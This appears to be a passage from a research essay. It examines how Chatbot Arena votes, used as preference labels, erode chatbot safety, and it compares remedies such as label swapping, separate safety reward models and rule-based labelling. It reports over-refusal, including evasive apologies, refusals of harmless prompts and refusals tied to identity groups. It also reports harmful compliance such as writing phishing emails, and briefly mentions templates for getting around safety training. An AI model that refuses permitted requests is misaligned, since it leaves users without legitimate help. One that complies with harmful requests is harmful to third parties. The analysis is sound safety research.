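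The developer decides how much each group's judgments count, whether deliberately or not, by choosing how many labels to collect from that group. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a common assumption that combining labels recovers a true signal when annotators disagree. The 73% in the invented example describes neither the users nor the annotators, and it would have been 50% if the developer had hired more annotators, so it is hard to see what the true signal would be.

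One reason to give the annotators more weight is that they can consider harm to people outside the conversation. But their labels may reflect a company's fear of bad publicity, and Anthropic's early harmlessness labels did produce chatbots that refused too much. The theory can be used to calculate the share of labels at which the annotators would prevail, but not to decide whether they should. People who think a chatbot should never write phishing emails would reject this calculation, because they believe no number of votes could make the email the better response. A separate safety score or a fixed rule would fit that view better than pooled labels.

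## What models learned from Arena votes

If Arena's votes reward compliance, a chatbot trained on them should refuse less. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) provided the first controlled evidence on this in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started with Tulu 2, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters that the research institute Ai2 had built from Meta's Llama 2. They used DPO to train a separate copy on each of 14 preference datasets. The copies started out identical, so the differences between them come mostly from the data.

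Tulu 2 began with a safety score of 91.8 out of 100. The copy trained on Arena's 2023 votes scored 67.3, and the copy trained on the 2024 votes scored 58.1. On separate tests of instruction following, both copies improved from 44.2 to about 51. Training on HH-RLHF instead raised the safety score slightly, to 93.1.

Llama 2 scored 32.7 on safety before Ai2 trained it to follow instructions. Training on the 2024 votes therefore undid more than half of Tulu 2's safety gain over Llama 2.

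A model can get better at following instructions without this loss in safety. Training on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 judged the responses, raised instruction following to 52.8 and left safety at 91.9. Each score comes from a single training run, but the loss is unlikely to be due to chance, because ten runs on UltraFeedback and various parts of it all ended with safety scores between 87.5 and 92.2.

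### What the safety score measures

The safety score averages two tests, ToxiGen and XSTest. ToxiGen's prompts are designed to elicit hateful text about particular groups. Ivison and colleagues asked each chatbot to continue 500 such prompts per group, then used a classifier to estimate what share of the continuations were toxic.

XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts that a chatbot should refuse and 250 safe ones that only look unsafe, such as a question about how Skynet wiped out humanity in the Terminator films. GPT-4 decided which responses were refusals. The result is an F1 score, which combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of unsafe prompts that the chatbot refused. If it refuses a share u of the unsafe prompts and a share s of the safe ones, then

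F1 = 400u / (200u + 250s + 200)

Refusing fewer safe prompts raises this score, and ToxiGen doesn't penalise it. If training on Arena's votes had only reduced Tulu 2's over-refusal, its safety score would have risen instead of falling. Some of the drop could still come from harmless responses, because a chatbot might answer an unsafe prompt by arguing against the idea, and GPT-4 may not have counted that as a refusal.

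The score penalises over-refusal fairly lightly. A chatbot that refused everything would get 61.5 on XSTest and presumably 100 on ToxiGen, for an average of about 81. Both copies trained on Arena's votes scored lower than that.

### More toxic text or fewer refusals

Ivison and colleagues average the two tests when they compare datasets, but their appendix lists Tulu 2's XSTest score separately, as 85.3. Its average is 91.8, so about 98.3% of its ToxiGen continuations must have been non-toxic. The table shows what each later safety score would mean if the entire fall had come from one test, and it includes a version trained with PPO on the 2023 votes.

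| Training | Safety score | XSTest score if ToxiGen didn't change | Toxic continuations if XSTest didn't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tulu 2) | 91.8 | 85.3 | 1.7% |
| 2023 votes, PPO | 79.4 | 60.5 | 26.5% |
| 2023 votes, DPO | 67.3 | 36.3 | 50.7% |
| 2024 votes, DPO | 58.1 | 17.9 | 69.1% |

Either test alone could account for the whole fall. A chatbot with no over-refusals that scored 17.9 on XSTest would be refusing only about 10% of unsafe prompts. Tulu 2 scored 85.3, so it must have refused at least 74% of them.

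The results on XSTest and ToxiGen most likely both got worse. Arena's voters penalised refusing more than anything else that Movva and colleagues measured, so refusals on XSTest probably became less common. Fewer refusals alone may also increase toxic text on ToxiGen, because a chatbot can avoid writing hateful text by declining to continue it.

Neither test covers everything Arena's voters might have taught the model. XSTest's unsafe prompts include requests for help with crimes, so they are fairly similar to the phishing request. But ToxiGen's prompts, as Ivison and colleagues used them, are all hateful, so they can't show whether a chatbot has become more toxic when answering ordinary questions. The tests also provide little evidence about sexual content, which voters seemed to favour for reasons beyond a dislike of refusals.

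### Whether voters prefer toxic text

Responses flagged as toxic tended to win in Zeng and colleagues' data, but many of the voters had asked for that content. The vote counts therefore support a narrower conclusion than Ivison and colleagues' inference that Arena's volunteers "generally prefer more toxic completions". A chatbot that learned only to do what it was asked would also score badly on ToxiGen, where the request is to continue a hateful passage.

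The fall in safety could even come largely from reasonable votes. The 2024 votes are from the release that Pasch appears to have used, and Ivison and colleagues also removed ties and conversations with more than one user message. Pasch's counts imply that about 34,000 votes remain. Fewer than 5% of them involved an ethical refusal, and some of those refusals were clearly mistaken.

A chatbot might learn from such votes to refuse less in general, including on XSTest's unsafe prompts. A person who voted against a chatbot for refusing to discuss cheating in video games would then have unintentionally helped train a chatbot that writes phishing emails. The experiment can't show how much of the loss came from votes like this and how much from votes for harmful answers.

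It also can't separate the effect of the votes from that of the prompts and responses, which also differ across the 14 datasets. One comparison suggests that the prompts matter a little. Ivison and colleagues trained a copy of the model on the part of UltraFeedback whose prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Although GPT-4 did the judging, the safety score fell by about 4 points to 87.5, the lowest result for any part of UltraFeedback. The two sets of Arena votes lowered it by 25 and 34 points.

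Training on preference labels other than Arena votes can also weaken refusals. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), every trained version of a model refused fewer toxic prompts than the untrained model did. The main trained model still refused about 85% of them, so its refusal rate fell by at most about 15 percentage points. Some of Tulu 2's loss may therefore be a side effect of preference training, but the UltraFeedback results make it unlikely that this explains most of it.

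A cleaner test would keep Arena's prompts and responses and change only the labels on refusals, as Movva and colleagues did with a reward model.

### Why PPO did less damage

Training Tulu 2 with PPO on the 2023 votes lowered its safety score by about 12 points, half the drop that DPO caused. Different prompts don't explain the gap because, according to Ai2's *Model Card for Tulu V2.5 PPO 13B*, the developers trained a reward model on the Arena data and then reused the same prompts for PPO.

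However, DPO went through the data three times and PPO only once. Ivison and colleagues also set β, the weight on staying close to the starting model, at 0.01 for DPO and 0.05 for PPO. In theory, both values are so small that the difference should hardly matter. Ethical refusals trailed by about 1.8 points in Pasch's counts, excluding ties, and with that gap even a β of 0.05 would multiply the odds of compliance by e^36. Neither chatbot came close to that, so how far training had progressed when it stopped probably mattered more than its theoretical endpoint.

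PPO also had few compliant answers to reward, because Tulu 2 refused most unsafe prompts at first. DPO doesn't need Tulu 2 to produce compliant answers, because it learns from responses that other chatbots had already written for Arena's users. This may make DPO less reliable, since *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) found that DPO's performance depends heavily on how far the preference data differ from the model's own outputs. Arena's responses come from dozens of other models, so the difference is probably large.

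The reward model may instead have only partly learned the preference against refusals, which would be less reassuring. In that case, PPO preserved safety because it learned less from the votes, and a reward model that fit the votes better would have reduced safety more. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Ai2 warns that it did not train the Tulu models to give safe responses during this phase. The experiment is therefore a good test of the effect of Arena votes alone, but safety would probably decline less in a commercial product trained only partly on those votes.

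### Training on labels that favour refusals

HH-RLHF kept Tulu 2's safety score high, but a high refusal rate can include many bad refusals. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) hand-sorted a sample of about 4,200 preferred responses from HH-RLHF's red-teaming data.

Only 11.8% of the responses were acceptable, meaning that the chatbot refused for safety reasons or explained helpfully why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot failed, for example by not understanding the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and had won because the alternative was worse. These categories involve judgement. When annotators sorted 400 responses twice, they agreed only moderately on individual responses, but the totals barely changed.

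The researchers then trained three small models that had no extensive safety training, so that any refusals would come from HH-RLHF. They trained each on the helpfulness data alone, on the full dataset, and on a version that left out prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The table shows how often each model refused XSTest's prompts.

| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
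|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full dataset | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | No identity terms | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full dataset | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | No identity terms | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full dataset | 26.0% | 62.5% |
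| OPT 2.7B | No identity terms | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Training on the full dataset made all three models refuse far more unsafe prompts and produce less toxic text. The chance that at least one of GPT-2 Large's 25 responses to a toxic prompt would be toxic fell from 54% to 16%, with smaller falls for the other two models.

But the models also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe prompts. The F1 formula gives GPT-2 Large a score of about 60, slightly worse than a chatbot that refuses everything would get.

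Many of these refusals were evasions. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2 Large's responses after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia replied that it didn't understand the question. Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so an apology for not understanding could count as one. A model that gave the same reply to the phishing request would score as safe even though it hadn't refused on ethical grounds, and the user would have good reason to rephrase the request and try again.

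The preferred responses are a likely source of this behaviour, since nearly half of those in the red-teaming data were failures of the same kind. DPO may not be the only cause, because the researchers first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses directly, and that step alone could have taught the evasions.

Tulu 2 probably didn't learn to over-refuse as badly from the same dataset. Its safety score of 93.1 means it scored at least 86.2 on XSTest, and a chatbot that refuses more than about 26% of safe prompts can't score that high. Tulu 2 was larger and could already follow instructions and refuse, so it had less to learn from the evasive examples.

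### Refusals tied to identity groups

How often the models refused safe prompts depended partly on which group a prompt mentioned. Chehbouni and colleagues substituted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe XSTest prompts about discrimination. GPT-2 Large refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-teaming data, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpfulness data. The models may have learned to treat a word as a sign of danger because it often appeared in hostile prompts.

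The test of this idea was to remove the prompts with identity terms, which reduced refusals of safe prompts for nearly all the terms. On XSTest as a whole, GPT-2 Large's refusals fell by about 11 percentage points for safe prompts and 12 for unsafe ones, so the model became less cautious in general. The effects on the other two models were smaller.

The removed prompts made up about 4% of the dataset. A similarly small share of Arena's 2024 votes involved ethical refusals, so those votes could plausibly change a chatbot's behaviour substantially.

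*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of newer models from several developers, found that safety training also protected some demographic groups better than others. It suggests that training data focus on the kinds of harm that get the most public attention and contain too few examples of others, such as abuse aimed at disabled people. A chatbot trained on too many hostile examples about a group may refuse innocent questions about it, while one trained on too few may leave the group unprotected.

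The audit also found that a model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts barely predicted whether it would comply with harmful ones. This supports Chehbouni and colleagues' objection to treating over-refusal as an unavoidable consequence of making models safer. But a comparison across developers can hide a trade-off that each of them faces. A developer with better data may do well on both measures, but any developer that adds refusals to its existing data may still increase over-refusal.

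### Praise and complaints in chat logs

Developers can also extract feedback from ordinary conversations, where users sometimes praise or complain about an answer in their next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such comments in conversations from Arena's site and from WildChat, a collection of logs from people who received free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations.

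In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. The researchers read examples and found that users tended to praise a chatbot for not refusing an inappropriate request. Many of the praised exchanges on Arena's site were attempts to get around safety training, and users praised the chatbot to encourage it to continue. A developer who rewarded every praised response would therefore reward some harmful compliance, much as one who trained on the votes would. Partly for this reason, Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints in their training experiments.

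Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses on Arena's site and under 1% in WildChat. These rates were about the same whether users had complained about the answer, praised it or done neither. This seems to conflict with the votes, in which refusals lose heavily.

The conflict may not be real. Each group contained 1,000 responses, including about 25 refusals on Arena's site, so complaints would have had to follow refusals about 50% more often for the difference to stand out from chance. GPT-4o mini also classified the users' comments with only 55% accuracy on fully annotated conversations, which would obscure any difference between the groups. And a user whose phishing request is refused may leave without complaining.

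## Changing the labels and separating safety from helpfulness

If votes against refusals teach a model to favour harmful compliance, swapping those labels should partly reverse the effect. Movva and colleagues tested this with reward models built on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They trained one on Arena's original votes and others after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs. They chose the pairs whose responses differed most on the refusal feature from their automated search.

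The reward model trained on the original votes chose the right response for 8.9% of the safety prompts in RewardBench 2, a reward model test where guessing scores 25%. Relabelling 1,000 pairs raised this to 46.2%. Scores for other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

Movva and colleagues first reported the result in October 2025 as "+37%", meaning percentage points (46.2 − 8.9 = 37.3). In relative terms, the score rose more than fivefold. The two Arena releases contain about 240,000 conversations before filtering, so the 1,000 pairs were probably 1% or 2% of the training data.

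### How the benchmark scores safety

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 450 safety prompts with four responses, one that declines all or part of the request and three that comply. The reward model scores each response separately and gets the prompt right only if the response that declines scores highest. By this measure, relabelling raised the number of correct choices from 40 to 208.

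A score of 8.9% is far below chance, so the original model had not merely failed to learn about safety. It had learned to score compliance higher. A rough conversion shows by how much. If w is the odds that the refusal beats any one compliant response, a standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(refusal comes first of four) = w / (w + 3)

A score of 8.9% implies that the refusal would beat a single compliant response about 23% of the time, and a score of 46.2% implies about 72%. Explicit refusals won roughly 22% of decided votes on Arena, so the reward model seems to have learned the voters' preference fairly accurately.

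The relabelled model still got more than half of the safety prompts wrong. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a reward model of the same size and apparently from the same base model, scored 93.1% in Malik and colleagues' results. Swapping 1,000 labels closed a little under half of the gap to that score. Swapping labels takes little work, but a developer who wanted a safe reward model would need to do more.

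### Whether the swapped labels reward over-refusal

The right answer to every safety prompt in RewardBench 2 is to decline, so a reward model that scored every refusal above every answer would get 100% on that section. That score wouldn't distinguish a model that rejects only harmful answers, such as a phishing email, from one that also rejects harmless ones, such as instructions for "killing" a frozen program. The benchmark's other sections are unlikely to expose the problem, since their wrong answers are mostly inaccurate or off-topic responses, not refusals.

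The older version of the benchmark, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), would have been more informative here. It uses pairs of responses, so guessing scores 50%. Refusing is the right response in 490 of the 740 safety pairs. In the other 250, the right response is to answer a harmless XSTest question rather than refuse it, so a reward model that always favoured refusing would get all 250 wrong. The table shows how often three reward models scored the right response higher.

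| Reward model | Dangerous requests | Offensive requests | Unsafe XSTest prompts | Safe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (Llama 3, 8B) | 93% | 97% | 100% | 87% |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | 93% | 83% | 81% | 42% |
| UltraRM-13B | 18% | 21% | 66% | 95% |

Like the model trained on Arena's original votes, UltraRM favours answering almost any request. Qwen has the opposite fault, favouring refusals for most of the innocent questions, though it matches ArmoRM on dangerous requests. Movva and colleagues' published scores are not enough to tell whether relabelling produced a model closer to ArmoRM or to Qwen.

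Movva and colleagues selected the pairs using a refusal feature that ignores the prompt, so a very firm refusal of an innocent question could be among the 1,000 strongest cases. They read examples from that end of the scale and found correct refusals of toxic requests, so such mistakes are probably uncommon there. But the feature is active in 16% of pairs, and a developer who kept swapping labels past the first 1,000 would reach more and more refusals that voters were right to reject.

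Swapping also reverses any vote that already favoured the refusal. If 100 of the 1,000 voters chose the refusal, swapping would create 100 new labels favouring the unsafe answer. Setting every label in the group to favour the refusal would avoid this.

Movva and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the relabelled data, and a better reward model doesn't guarantee a better chatbot. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train chatbots with PPO. Very low benchmark scores predicted weaker chatbots, but reward models that scored from about 50% to 69% overall produced chatbots that performed similarly. When the reward model and the chatbot came from different lines of models, the chatbot's performance dropped sharply, even if the reward model had scored well.

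The benchmark scores were much better at predicting how well a reward model could pick the best of 16 finished responses. The correlation was 0.87 across 113 reward models, but none of the seven tasks measured safety. So the 37-point gain is good evidence that a few labels can change which responses a reward model scores higher, but much weaker evidence about how often a finished chatbot would write the phishing email.

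### Dropping votes

Developers can also drop the troublesome votes instead of swapping them, though they have to drop more to get the same effect. Suppose refusals won 22 of 100 votes on phishing requests. Developers could produce an even split by swapping 28 of the losses or by dropping 56. Mistakes do less harm when votes are dropped. If the user wanted a realistic example for security training, swapping the vote would train the reward model to prefer the refusal, while dropping it would only remove that comparison from the training data.

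Meta used a filter of this kind for its Llama 2 chatbots. It left out pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would generally prefer the safer response (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Arena's votes suggest otherwise, at least when people judge answers to their own requests. Arena's voters also don't record whether each response is safe, as Meta's annotators did, so anyone filtering Arena's votes this way would need a moderation tool or a second group of judges. A moderation tool may well pass a politely worded phishing email.

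A filter that removes only the labels where the unsafe response won would, in the example, delete the 78 votes for the email and keep the 22 for the refusal. The remaining labels would be unanimous, and under the Bradley-Terry model no finite gap between the two responses' scores would then fit best, because a larger gap always lowers the loss. Few people would object to that for phishing, but for a crude joke that one developer would allow and another wouldn't, the filtered labels would show an agreement that wasn't in the original votes.

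Removing every preference pair that contains a refusal may remove the examples that teach a chatbot to refuse. Lambert and colleagues compared two versions of Zephyr, an open chatbot, that differ only in how the developers filtered the preference data. They attribute the lower safety score of one version, 61.0% against 74.3%, to the removal of refusals from its data. That version did slightly better on ordinary chat. On Arena, where most refusals lose, removing these pairs could have the opposite effect, because the votes would no longer discourage refusals. The separate preference for more sexual responses would remain.

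### Separate scores for safety and helpfulness

Both remedies so far force one label to record two judgements. Meta instead trained two reward models for Llama 2, one on helpfulness labels and one on safety labels, and combined their scores when training the chatbot:

score = safety score, if the prompt is tagged as risky or the safety score is below 0.15

score = helpfulness score, otherwise

Suppose the phishing email scores 0.05 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, while the refusal scores 0.95 and 0.2. If the prompt carries the tag, the email gets 0.05 and the refusal 0.95. Without the tag, the email still gets 0.05, because its safety score is below the threshold, and the refusal gets its helpfulness score of 0.2. The refusal scores higher in both cases. For the frozen program, a correct answer might score 0.8 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness. It would then get 0.9 and a refusal 0.2,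 so the same rule discourages over-refusal.

With this arrangement, a response's helpfulness can't offset its danger, as it can when all the labels feed one score. But this depends on the safety model being accurate. If it gave the email 0.2 instead of 0.05 and the prompt had no tag, the email would get its full helpfulness score of 0.9. Meta reported that the 0.15 threshold caught only 55% of unsafe responses in its tests, which helps to explain why the company also tagged risky prompts.

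Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, also collect two sets of labels but treat harm as a limit instead of a competing score. Annotators say which response is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful and whether each one is safe. The researchers train a reward model on the first kind of label and a cost model on the second, with costs above zero meaning harmful. The chatbot then has to

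maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ 0

In practice, training maximises reward − λ × cost. The weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Suppose the email's reward is 1.1 higher than the refusal's, and the costs are 2 for the email and −1 for the refusal. The email's advantage is then 1.1 − 3λ, so the refusal scores higher once λ passes about 0.37. Developers don't have to decide in advance how heavily to weigh harm against helpfulness, because training adjusts λ until the chatbot meets the limit.

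Dai and colleagues report that the share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2% over three rounds. From the second round on, they added prompts based on successful attacks on the previous round's chatbot, so part of the drop is due to the extra data.

A limit on the average cost can still allow harmful responses. With the costs above, a chatbot could write the phishing email a third of the time and have an average cost of zero (2 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3). Very safe answers to other prompts could also offset harmful ones. A stricter limit reduces the problem, but only a limit on each response would remove it.

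PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed, came out of the same line of work and labels helpfulness and harm separately. A developer could do the same with Arena's votes without altering them, by treating each vote as a helpfulness label, which is close to what Arena asks voters to judge, and paying other people to judge harm on sensitive prompts. This would roughly double the number of judgements on those prompts, but they are a small part of the total.

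Some developers collect ratings on many aspects of a response, such as accuracy, clarity and safety. ArmoRM, the balanced model in the table, predicts such ratings and weights them according to the prompt, so safety can count heavily for a phishing request and very little for a birthday poem. In Lambert and colleagues' tests, its overall safety score was 92.2%, compared with 87.8% for FsfairX, a conventional reward model also built on Llama 3. The separate ratings may explain some of the difference, but a conventional model with good training data can evidently score nearly as high.

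Ratings also help only if they cover harm. UltraFeedback, the dataset that left Tulu 2's safety score almost unchanged, has GPT-4 rate how well each response follows instructions and how truthful, honest and helpful it is, so a well-written phishing email could score well on all four.

### Written rules applied by a model

A developer who doesn't trust voters or annotators to judge harm can write down principles and have a language model apply them. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic kept people's labels for helpfulness but had a model choose the less harmful of two responses, guided by a short written principle. This costs far less than human labelling, and the developer can change the policy by editing a sentence instead of retraining annotators.

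The difficulty is in finding out why a particular label came out as it did. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, a study from October 2026, points out that in several later methods based on rules, a language model still decides whether each rule applies. The researchers tried to make these decisions open to inspection. Their language model only fills in a form. It records the topic of the prompt, whether the prompt asks for a method or for steps, whether it has an educational, historical or fictional purpose, and whether the response refuses or gives useful information. Eight fixed rules then turn the form into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst:

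1. helpful compliance
2. justified refusal
3. partial compliance
4. unjustified refusal
5. harmful compliance

The phishing request has a sensitive topic and asks the chatbot to produce something. Under the rules, the refusal is justified and the email is harmful compliance, so the refusal is preferred. The request about the frozen program has a harmless topic, so the answer is helpful compliance and a refusal is unjustified. Anyone can recompute the label from the stored form without running the language model again.

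Fixed rules also produce consistent errors, though a critic can see exactly which rule to change. A security trainer who explains why they need a sample phishing email gets the same verdict as a criminal, because an educational purpose doesn't excuse a request for a method. A response that explains how phishing works without supplying a usable email is classed as harmful compliance, the worst verdict, because it gives useful information on a sensitive request. Partial compliance covers only responses that neither refuse nor say anything useful.

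The researchers used these labels to train Gemma 4 12B, an open chatbot, with DPO on 465 pairs. They repeated the training five times with different random seeds. For comparison, they trained it on the same pairs with labels from an earlier version of the form, in which the labelling model could interpret the prompt differently for each response. The two sets of labels differed on 65 pairs.

| Training labels | Refused harmless prompts that look unsafe | Refused toxic prompts |
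|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Earlier form | 43.8% | 84.7% |
| Final form | 40.8% | 85.0% |

This is close to the experiment needed to follow up Movva and colleagues' result, in which a chatbot is trained twice on the same pairs with some of the labels reversed. Changing 65 labels lowered over-refusal by about 3 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 4.2). On toxic prompts, the final form led to 0.24 points more refusals, but the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.53, so the labels may have made no difference. Most of the 465 pairs compare a helpful answer with an unjustified refusal, and training on such pairs teaches a chatbot little about when to refuse.

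The researchers also had the same language model judge the responses directly, with the rules summarised in its instructions. The two methods disagreed on 93 of the 443 pairs for which both gave a preference. The chatbot trained on the direct judgements refused 45.6% of the harmless prompts, compared with 40.5% for one trained on the rule-based labels, and again there was no clear difference on toxic prompts. This favours the rules, but the pairs came from a set selected by the rule-based method, so the comparison wasn't quite fair.

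This method depends on the model filling in the form accurately. On 200 prompts that six people had also labelled, the model recorded a request for steps 43 times when there was none, and never missed a real one. Under these rules, that error makes refusals look justified too often. Worse, the model responded to 8 of 22 harmful prompts about self-harm with a refusal or a message of support instead of the completed form. A labelling system with this fault would produce no labels for some of the requests where they matter most.

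### Building pairs from scratch

A developer can also generate both responses in a pair, knowing from the start which one should be preferred. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's technical report on an open model released that December, describes how the company did this for its reward model. For each harmful prompt, the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. NVIDIA obtained the unsafe responses either with a template designed to get around safety training or by prompting a model directly and keeping what a moderation tool flagged. For each safe prompt, the preferred response is an ordinary answer that the tool passed, and the rejected one is a refusal that NVIDIA produced with another template.

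Swapping Arena's labels leaves out the second half of this recipe, the pairs in which a refusal loses because the request is harmless. A reward model trained only on swapped votes may learn to score refusals highly whatever the request, because refusals win in those pairs. NVIDIA's data includes both kinds of pair, so a model trained on it has to use the request to predict which response is preferred.

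The pairs have weaknesses of their own. Refusals made from templates may share stock phrases, and a reward model could learn to penalise those phrases instead of the mistake. If the moderation tool fails to flag the polite phishing email, the pairs won't include it as an example of what to reject. The pairs also contain only clear cases, so a reward model can learn little from them about responses that help with part of a request.

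NVIDIA combines safety and helpfulness in one score. Its reward model writes out its reasoning, gives each response a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and then ranks the two responses. The training data mix the constructed safety pairs with human annotations and a subset of Arena's 140,000 conversations from 2025. NVIDIA describes the subset as commercially friendly, which seems to refer to licensing, so it may still include votes against ethical refusals. If it does, the constructed pairs have to outweigh those votes. NVIDIA's report doesn't compare training with and without the safety pairs, so their effect is unknown.

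The wording of the preferred refusal also matters. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the refusals in a safety dataset into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reason that follows. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, using either the whole refusal or only the reason. The table shows how often two of the models complied with requests from two harmful and two harmless test sets.

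| Model | Safety examples | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: MaliciousInstruct | Harmless: XSTest | Harmless: OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Statement and reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | Statement and reason | 1% | 0% | 49% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | Reason only | 4% | 6% | 75% | 77% |

Without the stock statement, the models answered far more of the harmless questions. For example, Llama trained on full refusals declined to explain how to blow up a balloon, while the version trained on reasons gave instructions. Both declined to explain how to blow up a house. However, harmful compliance rose slightly on three of the four comparisons. The two versions did about equally well on tests that use tricks to get around safety training.

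To explain the result, Kim and Kim suggest that when a stock statement is repeated over hundreds of alarming prompts, the model learns to associate it with alarming words. A reason, by contrast, has to mention what is wrong with the request. Consistent with this, reasons that named the specific request reduced over-refusal more than generic ones, though they also slightly increased compliance with harmful requests.

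They trained the models to imitate these responses and did not use preference labels, so the finding may not carry over to RLHF or DPO. If it does, swapping votes has a drawback, because it promotes whatever refusal the original chatbot wrote, which on Arena was often a stock apology. A developer could instead keep the prompt and the unsafe response and write a better refusal, but nobody would have voted on the new pair.

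### Whether developers are overriding users

A vote on Arena records what a person chose. When a developer swaps it, the dataset contains a choice that the voter didn't make and may have explicitly rejected. One could object that this defeats the purpose of asking people. If developers correct votes they disagree with, they train on their own opinions while describing the data as human preferences. They could also use the same software outside safety, to find and swap votes against political lectures or against answers that recommend their products.

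The usual reply is that a vote shows only what the voter wants. The person who asked for the phishing email told the developer that it was useful, but the employees who would lose their passwords never saw the two responses. The user's satisfaction doesn't make it right to provide the email.

Overriding the vote may be consistent with what the voter believes about chatbots in general. Each user gains from the phishing emails they request and loses from those that others request, so a person can vote for their own and support a rule against writing them without contradicting themselves. Similarly, the participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* marked down individual refusals but named kinds of content that chatbots should refuse.

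This reply is convincing for phishing, but it applies to fewer of the swapped votes than one might expect. The examples that Movva and colleagues print are all requests for fiction. A developer has strong legal and moral reasons to refuse the worst of them even without an identifiable victim, but others are merely crude. If a chatbot writes a tasteless joke or a love scene between adult characters for someone who wanted it, nobody outside the conversation is harmed. A company may still refuse such requests to protect its brand or follow its own taste, but it shouldn't claim to be doing so on behalf of absent victims.

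The objection is strongest where the refusal was wrong. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals in Pasch's data. Even if many of those prompts were harmful in ways the tool missed, reversing every vote against a refusal would overrule many people with a fair complaint. Relabelling therefore needs to consider the request as well as the refusal, and the refusal feature doesn't take the request into account.

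Keeping separate labels meets part of the objection. The vote stays in the data as an accurate record of what the user found helpful, a second label records the judgement about harm, and anyone with access can see when the harm label outweighed the vote. If the developer swaps the preference labels instead, votes and corrections sit in the same column, and later users of the dataset can't tell them apart unless the developer has marked the changes. But separate labels don't give the employees a vote. Annotators or the people who write the rules still decide on their behalf, and the employees have no more say in choosing them than Arena's voters do.

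## Effects on leaderboards and developers' incentives

The votes that become preference labels also determine Arena's leaderboard, so a chatbot can lose rank by refusing to write phishing emails. Rank matters to developers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) call the site the de facto standard for comparing these models and say it greatly influences the media and the industry.

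### What a refusal costs in points

Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes together, then stretches the scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Votes don't include a reason, so a model that loses a vote for declining a phishing request drops in score just as it would for answering a programming question incorrectly.

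In Pasch's counts, ethical refusals made up about 2.7% of responses and won about 14% of decided votes. If a chatbot wins half its decided votes when it answers, refusing that often against opponents that never refuse would lower its overall win rate from 50% to 49% and its score by about 7 points. Refusing 10% of prompts would lower its score by about 25 points. If its opponents refused just as often, its score would not fall, because only differences between chatbots affect the scores.

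Seven points is less than the margin of error for many scores. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* cites two test entries with margins of error between 18 and 27 points. But leading chatbots have narrower margins because they collect far more votes, so a few points can decide their order. The loss is also much larger where refusals are common, as GPT-4's low rank on sensitive prompts showed.

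### Recalculating the ranking

Movva and colleagues swapped labels as they had for their reward model, so that refusals won pairs they had mostly lost, and then recalculated the scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Llama 4 Maverick fell five places, and the scores of 16 of the 30 chatbots changed by at least 50 points.

These shifts are surprisingly large. To gain 112 points, an average chatbot would have to turn about 16% of its decided votes from losses into wins, and a 50-point gain takes about 7%. The reward model experiment swapped at most 1,000 labels, which changes at most 2,000 results because each label counts for two chatbots. That could move 16 chatbots by 50 points only if they averaged no more than about 1,800 votes each, which seems low given that the two Arena releases contain about 240,000 conversations before filtering. The recalculation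 may have swapped more labels or used fewer votes, but the exact figures need some caution either way.

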